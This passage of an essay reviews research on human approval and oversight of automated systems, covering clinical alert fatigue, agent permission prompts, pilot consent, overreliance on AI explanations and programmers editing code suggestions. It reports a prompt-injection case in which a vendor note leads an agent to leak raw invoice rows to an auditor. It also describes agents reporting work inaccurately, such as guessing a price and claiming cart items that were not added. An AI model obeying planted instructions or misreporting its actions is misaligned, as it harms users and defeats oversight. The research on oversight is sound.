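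The data fitted the overload explanation well. For each extra reminder a clinician received per patient visit, her likelihood of accepting any given reminder was 30% lower in relative terms, so a clinician who accepted 20% of her reminders would accept 14% with one more per visit. About a quarter of the reminders were repeats for the same clinician and patient within the year, and each rise of five percentage points in that share also went with a 10% relative drop in acceptance. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, which counts against the idea that busyness itself is the cause.

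The researchers found no desensitisation when they followed six newly introduced reminders for at least six months. Acceptance fell after an early peak for only one, a flu vaccination reminder for older patients, many of whom had probably had the injection elsewhere by late in the season. This is limited evidence, because six reminders are few and the clinicians were already receiving thousands of alerts a year, so any desensitisation may have happened before the study began. In an earlier randomised trial that Ancker and colleagues cite, clinicians' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

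Clinicians can also keep accepting an alert at a steady rate for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* concerns a warning that appears only when a patient's genes make certain common painkillers riskier. Clinicians accepted it 63% of the 2,361 times it appeared, and the yearly rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024. Their decisions seem to have depended heavily on what they knew about the patient. They accepted the alert 40% of the time when the patient had a record of taking such a painkiller before, and about 96% of the time for other patients, as calculated from the published counts.

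### When overriding is the right answer

The difference between those two groups of patients shows why an override rate can't be used as an error rate. A doctor often has information that the software lacks. If a patient has taken a drug for years without trouble, the doctor may learn nothing new from an alert about it, though the alert may still be worth considering if the patient's genes make the drug riskier.

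In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode 59.6% of alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, and had to choose a reason from a list each time. In nearly nine out of ten overrides, they said they would first measure the blood pressure again, review the patient's records or talk to the patient. These are sensible steps before changing someone's medication, but choosing a reason takes one click and doesn't prove that the clinician followed through.

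Other alerts are faulty from the start. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that told doctors to check a new patient's list of home medicines. It appeared if they opened the list before the pharmacists had finished their part of the work. Dismissing it was then the correct response, but the hospital's log would have counted the dismissal as an ignored safety warning.

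If clinicians override too many alerts, a hospital can introduce a *hard stop*, an alert they can't click past. Strom and colleagues tested a near-hard stop in a randomised trial published in 2010. The trial concerned warfarin, a blood thinner that can cause serious bleeding when combined with a particular antibiotic. Prescribers who met the near-hard stop gave up the order 57% of the time, compared with about 14% in a control group under standard practice. But the trial ended early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed. The alert succeeded as measured by catch rate, but it caused harm by forcing false refusals on prescribers who might have made the right decision themselves.

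*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, published in 2026, reports the same effect on a larger scale at a hospital where software sorts its objections to prescriptions into three levels. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 1%. The overall rate was about 33%. The levels cover different problems, so the differences don't result only from how forceful the alerts are. The paper recommends mandatory alerts for drugs that a patient must not have and reminders for low-risk matters. Prescriptions for the wrong condition were among those that went through most often, because the hospital had downgraded that objection to a reminder.

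An agent's yes-or-no prompt resembles the middle level. The person can't proceed without answering, but she can always answer yes.

### A reasonable guess

Clicking yes without reading can be reasonable. Suppose a programmer gets 100 prompts a day and needs 15 seconds to read each one properly. That takes 25 minutes a day, or more than eight hours in a month of 20 working days. Suppose also that one command in 2,000 would do damage, which is one a month. Even if she always caught it, reading every prompt would be worthwhile only if the damage were worse for her than losing a day's work. Skipping the reading makes sense if the command would overwrite a file she can restore in a minute, but it is a serious mistake if the command would delete her company's customer records, and she can't tell which without reading it. The loss may also fall mostly on her employer or its customers, which gives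 her less reason to spend the eight hours.

People appear to adjust to odds like these without calculating them. Ancker and colleagues mention *probability matching*, the tendency to respond to a signal about as often as it has been useful. A clinician who has found one alert in ten useful may come to act on about one in ten. That would be fine if she picked the right one, but if she hasn't read the alerts, she is choosing at random, like the hypothetical email reviewer who refused 3% of messages.

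Seeing a risky request often can also make it look normal. One woman told Felt and colleagues that she used to worry about apps that requested her location, but gradually stopped because so many of them did, even though a common request isn't necessarily safe. A user could likewise stop worrying about deletion commands if an agent routinely asks to run them.

It can be hard to tell whether someone is guessing or repeating an earlier answer. When a reminder came up again for the same patient, Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians overrode it 88% of the time if they had overridden it the first time, but 52% of the time if they had accepted it. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58%. Much of this repetition is surely legitimate, since the patient and the reasons were usually the same. Repeating an answer becomes a problem when the situation has changed. In a 2009 browser experiment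 that Vance and colleagues summarise, people remembered how they had answered earlier warnings and gave the same answer to new ones, even when the risk or the context was different.

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts* describes how overriding false alarms can become a habit that leads clinicians to also miss alerts that could prevent harm. Chrome's certificate warnings fit this pattern. The most common error, a certificate from an issuer that the browser didn't trust, made up 56% of the warnings. People clicked through 82% of these, and about half of the clicks came within 1.7 seconds. They clicked through 57% of the less common warnings about expired certificates, and half of those clicks came within 2.7 seconds. Akhawe and Felt interpret the difference in speed as a sign of fatigue. They also suggest that an expired certificate may surprise people because it often appears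 on a site that worked the day before.

Experience rarely corrects a user's guess that an action is safe to approve. She finds out at once if a command she approved breaks the program, but if the command copies a password to an outside server, everything on her screen may look normal, and she will count that prompt as another that turned out fine.

### The cost of stopping

People can dismiss even an accurate and important prompt if it comes at a bad moment. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians said that they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart. One had opened the chart for a specific purpose and said that "updating the resuscitation right then is not a priority". This clinician had read and understood the alert, but dismissed it because it interrupted a different task, not because of habituation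 or a guess that it was a false alarm.

Programmers likewise get permission prompts in the middle of a project, with their minds on the result. Saying no also takes more work than saying yes. After a yes, the agent carries on, but after a no, the person has to explain what was wrong, then wait for and read another proposal, or do the job herself. In designs like LangChain's, the agent sits idle until she answers. Someone who is unsure and in a hurry therefore has a reason to say yes that is unrelated to whether the command is safe.

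The blood-pressure alert also let clinicians choose "Remind me next visit", which they did in 15% of cases. Only a tenth of those deferrals were by people who had clicked it more than once, so clinicians don't seem to have used it mainly to put the matter off forever. An approve-or-deny prompt has no option to defer, so a person who means "not now" has to stop the agent or let the command run.

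## Does better evidence make a yes-or-no decision work?

A person who reads every prompt carefully can still approve a harmful action if the prompt leaves out the fact that matters. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the company's outside auditor only the summary totals. A vendor's note that the agent reads contains planted instructions, which lead it to copy individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name looks ordinary. Someone can see the problem only by connecting the file to the rows copied into it and to the user's original instruction.

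Hossain and colleagues call this a *cumulative* violation, because each step looks harmless on its own. A *local* violation is visible in the request itself, such as a file going to a forbidden recipient. Displaying the recipient prominently would help people catch local violations, but it wouldn't help with the invoices.

### Four screens for the same request

Hossain and colleagues tested what a prompt should contain by having 80 people approve or deny an agent's requests. Each person used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions.

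The plain prompt gave a short description of the action. A more detailed prompt added the exact arguments, such as the file and the recipient. The log screen also showed the user's original instruction and a list of everything the agent had done, in chronological order. The consequence screen contained the same facts as the log, but quoted the instruction at the top and put a statement of the action's combined effect just above the buttons. In the invoice case, the statement was that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and would go to the auditor. The person had to judge whether that broke the instruction, and could open the steps the statement was based on.

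| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | d′ | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23.4 s |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 38.6 s |
| Consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33.2 s |

When calculated from the pooled counts, d′ (sensitivity) rose and c (reluctance to refuse) fell with each richer screen. Most of the improvement came from having the facts at all. Harmful approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the plain prompt and the log, and by another 8.3 with the consequence screen. It is unsurprising that the facts helped, since neither of the two simpler screens showed the instruction the agent was supposed to follow.

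Comparing the log with the consequence screen is a better test of design because both showed the same facts. People approved 39 of 120 harmful requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the consequence screen. After adjusting for the type of task and other differences, Hossain and colleagues estimate a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so there may be no benefit. The evidence that the consequence screen made decisions faster is somewhat stronger, with a saving of about five seconds per decision and an interval that just excludes zero. People did not find the work noticeably easier than with the log, and they rated both screens as much more demanding than the plain prompt.

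The researchers recruited unpaid volunteers through social media and did not register their analysis plan in advance. With only 20 people per screen, a few unusually careful or careless participants could shift a whole row of the table. Half the requests were harmful, and people tend to miss a larger share of bad cases when those cases are rare.

When harmful requests are rare, most of the extra refusals also fall on legitimate ones. Suppose an office receives 1,000 requests a month, 30 of them harmful, and its staff perform exactly as the volunteers did. With the consequence screen, they would stop about nine more harmful requests than with the plain prompt, but they would block about 57 more legitimate ones and spend twice as long on each decision.

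The consequence screen had no advantage for violations that depended on a connection across several steps, and people approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too compressed when data has passed through several files, and suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation. Wording also matters in simpler cases. A permitted file of totals still comes from raw invoice rows, so the reviewer needs to know whether the file contains the rows themselves.

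The statement also has to be correct. In this system, software records the agent's calls and tracks which files came from which, without relying on the agent's description of its work. In a separate test with 120 violations, the software flagged 107, reported incomplete evidence for six and missed seven. The volunteers saw only correct statements, so the experiment didn't measure how many people would notice a wrong one. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a confident but mistaken summary could cause the automation bias that the screen is meant to prevent.

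### When the process looks reasonable

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) also tried to improve the trace of an agent's steps, with less encouraging results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports their three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In one task, people used the agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. Most often, the agent failed to find the youth price and estimated it. This happened to six people. Three of them noticed but still did not reach the correct answer. In another task, a participant ordering pizza and side dishes read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the cart contained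 only two.

The researchers then tested different summaries of finished tasks. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a checklist of what the task required and what the agent had assumed. The two designs were tested on different tasks, so part of the gap may be because the errors in the checklist tasks were easier to spot. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process made sense. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable."

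The process often *was* reasonable. To compare aquarium tickets, it makes sense to open the website, find the prices, multiply by the number of visits and subtract. An agent that invents the youth price follows the same steps, so a flowchart of its work may look just like one of a correct run. A reviewer who asks whether she would have done it the same way is checking the plan, but the mistake is inside one of the steps. Missing steps can be hard to notice too. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who agreed with a model's answer tended to trust it even when its reasoning was flawed, and they accepted omitted steps that seemed too obvious to mention.

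For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface that linked the checklist to the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it brought up the relevant screenshot. Every participant judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace, and half the answers were wrong.

Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, which is only two more correct judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that people missed 11 of 24 errors with either interface, so the gain came entirely from people rejecting fewer correct answers. When people found an error, they took about 230 seconds instead of 271, although the interval for that difference includes zero. When they missed one, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

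The green ticks may explain some of the false confidence. The researchers filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as complete got a tick. This is a good reason to build the evidence from an independent record, as Hossain and colleagues did. The comparison may understate what the new interface can do, since participants could use the web and many did the task themselves under both conditions.

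Participants tended to check whatever was easy, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. One said they could confirm particular facts but not whether the agent's search had been complete. A trace lists what the agent did, so it doesn't show a better source that the agent never opened.

Better evidence can also make a yes-or-no choice more frustrating. Once a reviewer sees that the youth price is a guess, she probably wants to supply the real price rather than approve or reject the whole calculation. In the first study, four of the 12 participants wanted to give the agent an alternative when it asked them to accept or reject an action. In the last study, three participants wanted to change the listed requirements and assumptions and have the agent act on the changes.

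### Looking only where the agent looks

The agent's choices also influence what a supervisor sees. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied websites with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked consent boxes and hidden fees. Participants did some tasks alone and supervised an agent on others by watching a recording, which they could pause or skip if they disagreed with an action. They avoided the manipulation more often when supervising than when working alone for ten of the 16 designs, and less often for two. For example, 80% avoided harmful default settings when supervising, compared with 33% when working alone.

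Yet people said they had not noticed a manipulative design in 66% of cases when supervising, compared with 59% when working alone. Supervisors often avoided the design by stopping the agent as soon as it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, without identifying what was wrong with the page. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected. "I did not even see other ones," one participant said. Supervision therefore raised the catch rate but left people with a poorer understanding of the page, and those who hadn't seen the alternatives could not judge whether the agent had chosen well.

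Thirteen participants also complained that they had to guess why the agent did what it did. Adding an explanation may not solve this, because an explanation can persuade people without helping them check. In an experiment in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), people checked facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 30% of the facts were wrong. Some participants got the whole article, some got the three most relevant paragraphs, and some got an AI-written explanation of the answer. People who got the paragraphs checked faster than those who got the whole article, and about as accurately. People who got the explanations were also faster, but they missed more errors, even though they could read in some of the explanations that the answer was wrong. For complicated answers, the whole article may still be the safest choice.

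Explanations are hardest to judge when people cannot work out the answer themselves. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates an AI's answers to very difficult science and mathematics problems. Half the answers were wrong, and each of the five groups had 25 people. The published rates imply that people who saw only the answer accepted 61% of the right answers and 53% of the wrong ones. These rates were 75% and 58% with a one-sided explanation, and 68% and 47% with arguments both for and against the answer.

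Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The overall figures support a weaker claim, because people who read the AI's full reasoning trace were also right 60% of the time, the same as those who read both sides. The trace readers accepted more answers, both right and wrong, so much of the difference between the two groups seems to be in how readily they said yes. That difference still matters when people approve an agent's actions, because accepting a bad proposal can do far more harm than questioning a good one.

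### Pilots who had to consent

Aviation researchers studied human approval of automated actions decades before language-model agents existed. Under *management by consent*, an aircraft's automation proposes a change and carries it out only if the pilot agrees. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents while responding to air traffic control instructions. Each descent contained a different conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse or intervene. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation go ahead.

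Sometimes the instruction was faulty. Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, give the example of an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. In other cases the instruction was sound, but the automation would carry it out in an undesirable way. Pilots were particularly bad at detecting undesirable actions of this kind, and worst when the automation did *more* than they expected.

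Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, explains why extra actions are easy to miss. Pilots of highly automated aircraft tend to look for the changes they expect instead of scanning all their instruments. When a pilot enters a different landing runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude limits for the descent, on the assumption that the aircraft will approach from another direction. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the pilot to respect those limits. But the pilot sees the runway change she asked for and has no particular reason to check anything else. Similarly, a person who approves an agent's request to reschedule a meeting could confirm the new time and overlook that the agent has removed two guests.

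Poor displays made errors harder to catch. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page containing the necessary information still missed the error, because the page was crowded with similar-looking numbers. Reviewers may miss errors in a long log of an agent's actions for the same reason, even if the log contains every relevant fact.

Time pressure made pilots more likely to miss conflicts. According to research reviewed in Olson's *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), people in a hurry use less of the available information, give more weight to the sources they consider important and tend to stick with one strategy. Olson found that pilots also missed more conflicts when they had high trust in air traffic control or low trust in the automation, which suggests that distrusting a machine doesn't make someone good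 at checking it.

A 1999 simulator study that Olson describes bears directly on whether people should only approve a proposal or help make it. Software loaded air traffic control's instructions straight into the flight computer, which left pilots less aware of the aircraft's current state and less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above their own. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some pilots assumed the autopilot was faulty and tried to fix it. Entering the altitude by hand may have kept pilots aware of it, though Olson also notes that wrong entries are a common cause of departures from air traffic control's instructions.

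### The cost of checking

The effort needed to check a proposal helps explain these mixed results. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its likely benefit, often without being aware of it. A person can do the task herself, check the AI's answer or accept it unchecked. Accepting takes almost no effort, so an explanation will change her behaviour only if it makes checking much easier. If reading the explanation takes as long as doing the task, many people will skip it.

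Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only its answer, while others also saw its proposed route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. The researchers measured *overreliance*, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted.

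Highlighting the route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares. Solving a maze that size from scratch takes a lot of work, while following a highlighted line is fairly easy. When the researchers described the route in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong answers about as often as they did with no explanation at all. The words gave the same route, but participants had to trace it through the maze themselves.

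The researchers also made the mistake extremely obvious by turning the line blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version. In another experiment, raising the reward for each correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents reduced overreliance, so people check more when they have more to gain. This is evidence against the view that overreliance is an unavoidable feature of human thinking.

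Real decisions may not work like the mazes. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found that explanations showing which features of a case had influenced the AI had the opposite effect, reducing overreliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones. The two results are compatible if an explanation's usefulness depends on whether the person can recognise a mistake in it. Anyone can see that a line crosses a wall, however large the maze, but a list of the factors behind a medical prediction, for example, is of little use to someone who doesn't know how much each factor should count.

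In the maze experiments, a wrong answer also always came with a visibly wrong route. An agent's explanation can look sensible even when the answer is wrong, as it did when the aquarium agent made up a price. To check that price easily, a reviewer would need a link to its source or a clear notice that the agent had found none.

Approval prompts can't always make mistakes as obvious as the blue line did. Software that can mark where a route crosses a wall could also reject the route without asking anybody. In the invoice case, a person has more to do. Software can trace where the attachment came from, which would take her a long time. She can then decide whether the auditor should have it.

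## What do programmers do with suggested code they can edit?

People who check an agent's work often want to correct it, which a yes-or-no prompt doesn't let them do. Programmers have been able to correct suggestions for years with *code completion*, software that suggests the next piece of code as they type and lets them change any of it. The best-studied example is GitHub Copilot, which went on general release in June 2022.

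*Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) describes how Copilot worked in summer 2022. When a programmer pauses, Copilot sends part of her code to a language model, which predicts how the code might continue. The prediction appears in grey after her cursor and can be anything from the rest of a line to a whole function. If she presses Tab, the grey text becomes ordinary code in her file. If she presses Escape or types something different, it disappears. She can influence the suggestion by first writing a comment that describes what she wants, and she can edit accepted code as if she had typed it herself.

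A programmer can often reasonably press Tab to accept suggested code before checking it, provided that she checks it later. The code does nothing until somebody runs it, and she can remove it with another keystroke. She can also test it, and on many projects a colleague reads it before it becomes part of the product. An agent's command, by contrast, runs as soon as she approves it, and if it deletes a folder, she may have no later chance to object.

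Refusing a suggestion also takes little effort. A programmer can dismiss it by continuing to type, while a permission prompt holds up the agent until the person answers. This makes acceptance rates hard to compare. Copilot's users accepted 27% of its suggestions in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022), whereas Claude Code's users approve more than nine in ten of its permission prompts. Programmers may not have considered many of the suggestions they passed over, so the lower rate doesn't mean that they read completions more critically. For this reason, *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) counts a suggestion as cancelled only if the user presses Escape, clicks the mouse or moves the cursor. In the study by Mozannar and colleagues, programmers accepted about 80% of the suggestions they were actively examining, but only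 12% of those that appeared while they were thinking about what to write next.

### Accepting first and checking later

Mozannar and colleagues asked 21 people at a large technology company to spend up to 20 minutes on a programming task with Copilot. Immediately afterwards, each person watched a recording of their screen and labelled every segment with one of 12 activities, such as writing new code or waiting for a suggestion. This method captures thoughts that a keystroke log can't, but it relies on people remembering them correctly. More than half the participants had never used Copilot before.

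Checking suggestions took 22.4% of the average session, more than any other activity. Writing new code took 14%.

One of the 12 labels was "deferring thought for later", which meant accepting a suggestion without fully checking it but planning to do so. Participants used it 61 times, often for good reasons. Suggestions appeared in grey, without the colours code editors use to distinguish the parts of a program, so some people accepted a suggestion in order to read it properly. Copilot also tended to offer code one line at a time. In one example, it suggested a line that used a function called "cost", which didn't exist yet, and suggested the function only later, so nobody could have judged the line until then.

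After accepting a suggestion in this way, programmers checked it immediately 53.2% of the time. They may have returned to some of the other 46.8% later or found problems when they ran the program. Counting these later checks raised the average checking time for deferred suggestions from 3.25 seconds to 15.2 seconds. The median was only 6.5 seconds, so a few long checks account for much of the average. Measuring only how long the grey text stayed on screen would miss most of the checking.

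Programmers later edited 53% of the suggestions they had put off checking, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. This difference is to be expected, because someone who checks first can reject a bad suggestion instead of repairing it. The researchers didn't count the errors in the finished programs, so their results don't show how well people checked.

### How much accepted code survives

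Because people accept code they haven't checked, Mozannar and colleagues recommend measuring how many accepted suggestions are still in the program after, say, ten minutes. Ziegler and colleagues at GitHub were already collecting such data. They recorded whether each accepted suggestion was unchanged after 30 seconds and again after two, five and ten minutes, and also counted suggestions as "mostly unchanged" if the edit distance was below 33%.

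They then compared these measures with survey answers from 2,047 users. People who accepted a larger share of suggestions tended to feel more productive, although the correlation was weak (0.24). Every measure of the code's survival had an even weaker correlation with feeling productive.

In the *Lost at C* experiment, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) traced each line of students' finished programs back to its origin. About 34% of the lines came from AI suggestions, and the students had altered slightly more than half of those.

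Survival says little about quality, however, because an error that nobody notices survives just as well as good code.

### Does editing remove the faults?

Early experiments on security had conflicting results. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 33 people an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model and had 14 others work without one. Most participants were students. The assistant produced code in a separate window, and its users could copy the code into their own program and edit it there.

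One task was to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". Only 12% of the people with the assistant wrote a secure version, compared with 29% of those without it. One participant asked the assistant to add the restriction, received code that checked whether a file's address began with "/safedir", and used it unchanged. The check looks sensible, but two dots in a file's address mean "go up one folder", so "/safedir/../payroll" passes the check but leads outside the folder. Anyone who knew this could have fixed the code quickly. The participant understood the requirement but didn't see that the code failed to meet it.

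People with the assistant wrote less secure code on four of the five tasks, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. The size of the harm is uncertain, and the overall difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056) after the researchers adjusted for programming experience and security training.

Perry and colleagues also measured how far each answer differed from the closest code the assistant had produced. In 87% of the secure answers, participants had made significant changes. The insecure answers ranged from close copies to heavy rewrites, so heavy editing didn't guarantee a secure answer. Editing may not be what made the secure answers secure, because people who know more about security are better at spotting what to change. On most tasks, participants with security experience copied less of the assistant's code.

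Sandoval and colleagues found much less harm. They gave 58 students two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C, a language in which dangerous mistakes with the computer's memory are easy to make. About half had a completion tool. The researchers concluded that the rate of serious flaws per line was at most 10% higher with the tool than without it.

They also traced 564 flaws in the assisted students' programs back to where they came from:

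| Origin of the code | Share of lines | Share of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the student | 60% | 63% |
| Suggested by the AI and left unchanged | 16% | 16% |
| Suggested by the AI and edited | 18% | 20% |

Edited suggestions had about as many flaws per line as those students left unchanged. This doesn't prove that editing failed to improve the code. Students may have edited the suggestions that were worst to begin with, and the researchers could count only the flaws that remained, not those students had removed, so they couldn't calculate what share of the flaws students caught.

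The two experiments differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why their results differ. Perry and colleagues gave participants two hours for all the tasks, most of which involved encryption, databases or file access. Their one task in C also showed no clear harm. Both experiments used models from 2022, which were far weaker than those of 2026.

The problem persists with newer tools. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) describes an experiment in which 44 professional developers did security tasks with and without Copilot. Copilot helped them write code that worked, particularly on harder tasks. But nobody wrote a fully secure program under either condition, although the developers knew that the researchers would assess security. They could change any line, but many didn't realise that their code was unsafe. Only a few explicitly considered security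 while using Copilot, and asking it about security produced a safer version only some of the time. Since the developers also failed without Copilot, the editable suggestions can't be the whole explanation.

### Experienced developers on their own projects

People who know a program well reject and rewrite a lot of what AI gives them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 real tasks. The developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a chat window and an agent that can change files.

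Developers in METR's study accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs. All of them said they had to modify its code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. Three quarters said they read every line. In screen recordings of work where they were allowed to use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. The figure in the Copilot study was much higher, but those participants labelled their own thoughts, while METR's staff labelled what they could see on screen.

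Some of the necessary corrections depended on knowledge that wasn't written down. One developer said his team knew it had to keep a particular line because of an odd case involving older data, and that this was very hard to convey to the model. Someone new to the project could read the AI's version carefully and have no reason to object.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. The finished work looked about equally good with or without it, and another developer usually reviewed the work before it went into the project. The trial suggests that experts can maintain their standards while using AI, but Becker and colleagues planted no errors, so they couldn't measure what share of errors the developers caught. The statement about reading every line may be unreliable, because the same developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

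The slowdown is probably out of date. In a later experiment with 57 developers that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% among those who had taken part in the first trial and by 4% among newcomers. Both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR considers them unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks for that reason. METR thinks AI was probably saving developers more time by early 2026 than a year earlier, but can't say how much.

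### Do programmers understand what they accept?

METR's developers already understood their projects, whereas the 52 programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) worked with a *library* (a package of ready-made code) that they had never used. Shen and Tamkin, who did the research through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, asked them to complete two tasks with the library, Trio, which helps a program do several things at once. A random half could use a chat assistant that saw their code and could write the full solution on request. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

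People with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, and they weren't significantly faster on average. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience. More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, though Anthropic describes them as mostly junior. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code and smallest on questions about reading it. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to practice, because people without the assistant ran into more errors and had to solve them alone.

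The average hides large differences between ways of using the assistant. After watching the recordings, the researchers sorted 24 of the people who had it into six groups:

| What people did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
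| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with a few questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The two people in the top row pasted in AI-written code, just like those who had the AI write everything, so a record of accepted code would look almost the same for both groups. But the people in the top row then questioned the assistant until they understood what they had pasted. The people in the bottom row spent the longest working on the code and learned the least, so time and activity are poor signs of understanding here too.

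These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions might have scored well anyway. The quiz tested what people had learned about Trio in general. Someone could do badly on it and still have a fair idea of what her own program did, though she would probably struggle to find out why it failed.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a much larger study, supports this but can't establish the cause. It followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement for most users, but not for those who had reached elite competitions. The researchers propose that some people use AI in place of practice while others use it to practise better, and that contests which forbid AI select for the second group.

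### Highlighting what to edit

If people can't examine every word of a suggestion, software might show them where to look. A language model writes code in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible token a probability, so an editor could highlight the tokens with low probabilities. But a low probability often means only that there were many good options. For example, a programmer can name a variable in dozens of ways, so even a good name may have a low probability.

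In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared this method with highlighting the tokens that a programmer would probably need to change. To find those tokens, they had six people correct each of three faulty AI-written programs, then highlighted every token that at least four of the six had edited. Thirty other programmers had ten minutes to correct each of the same programs, one with each kind of highlighting and one with none.

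| | No highlights | Low model probability | Likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 74% | 35% |
| Same tokens left unchanged when not highlighted | – | 77% | 54% |

One of the programs converted numbers to base 7 but added an extra zero to every answer. The highlighting based on likely edits marked only that zero. The highlighting based on probability marked several correct words, such as "if" and "return". One participant said there were so many of these marks that he ignored them.

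Highlighting the code that programmers were likely to edit made them significantly faster than highlighting by probability, though the advantage over no highlights was less certain. The differences in tests passed could have been due to chance. Many programmers ran out of time, which makes both results harder to interpret.

Highlights might also discourage people from checking the rest of the code, but the published averages show no sign of this. When likely edits were highlighted, people left 87% of the unhighlighted tokens unchanged. With no highlights, they left 79% of all tokens unchanged, and the averages imply that this rises to about 87% when the faulty tokens are excluded. The base 7 program gives weak evidence that highlights did discourage checking. Deleting the highlighted zero was enough to pass all the tests, but the program still failed in one unusual case that the tests didn't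 cover. Three of the nine people with this highlighting stopped at that point, as did two of the 11 with no highlights, and the three with highlighting finished sooner on average.

The experiment was close to a best case, because the highlights came from people who had already corrected the same programs. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that a general version could learn from records of what programmers edit. Such a system would have a serious weakness, because it would learn what people usually change rather than what is wrong. If most programmers overlook the problem with "/safedir", for instance, the records would contain few corrections of it and the system wouldn't highlight that line.

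### Reading an agent's changes

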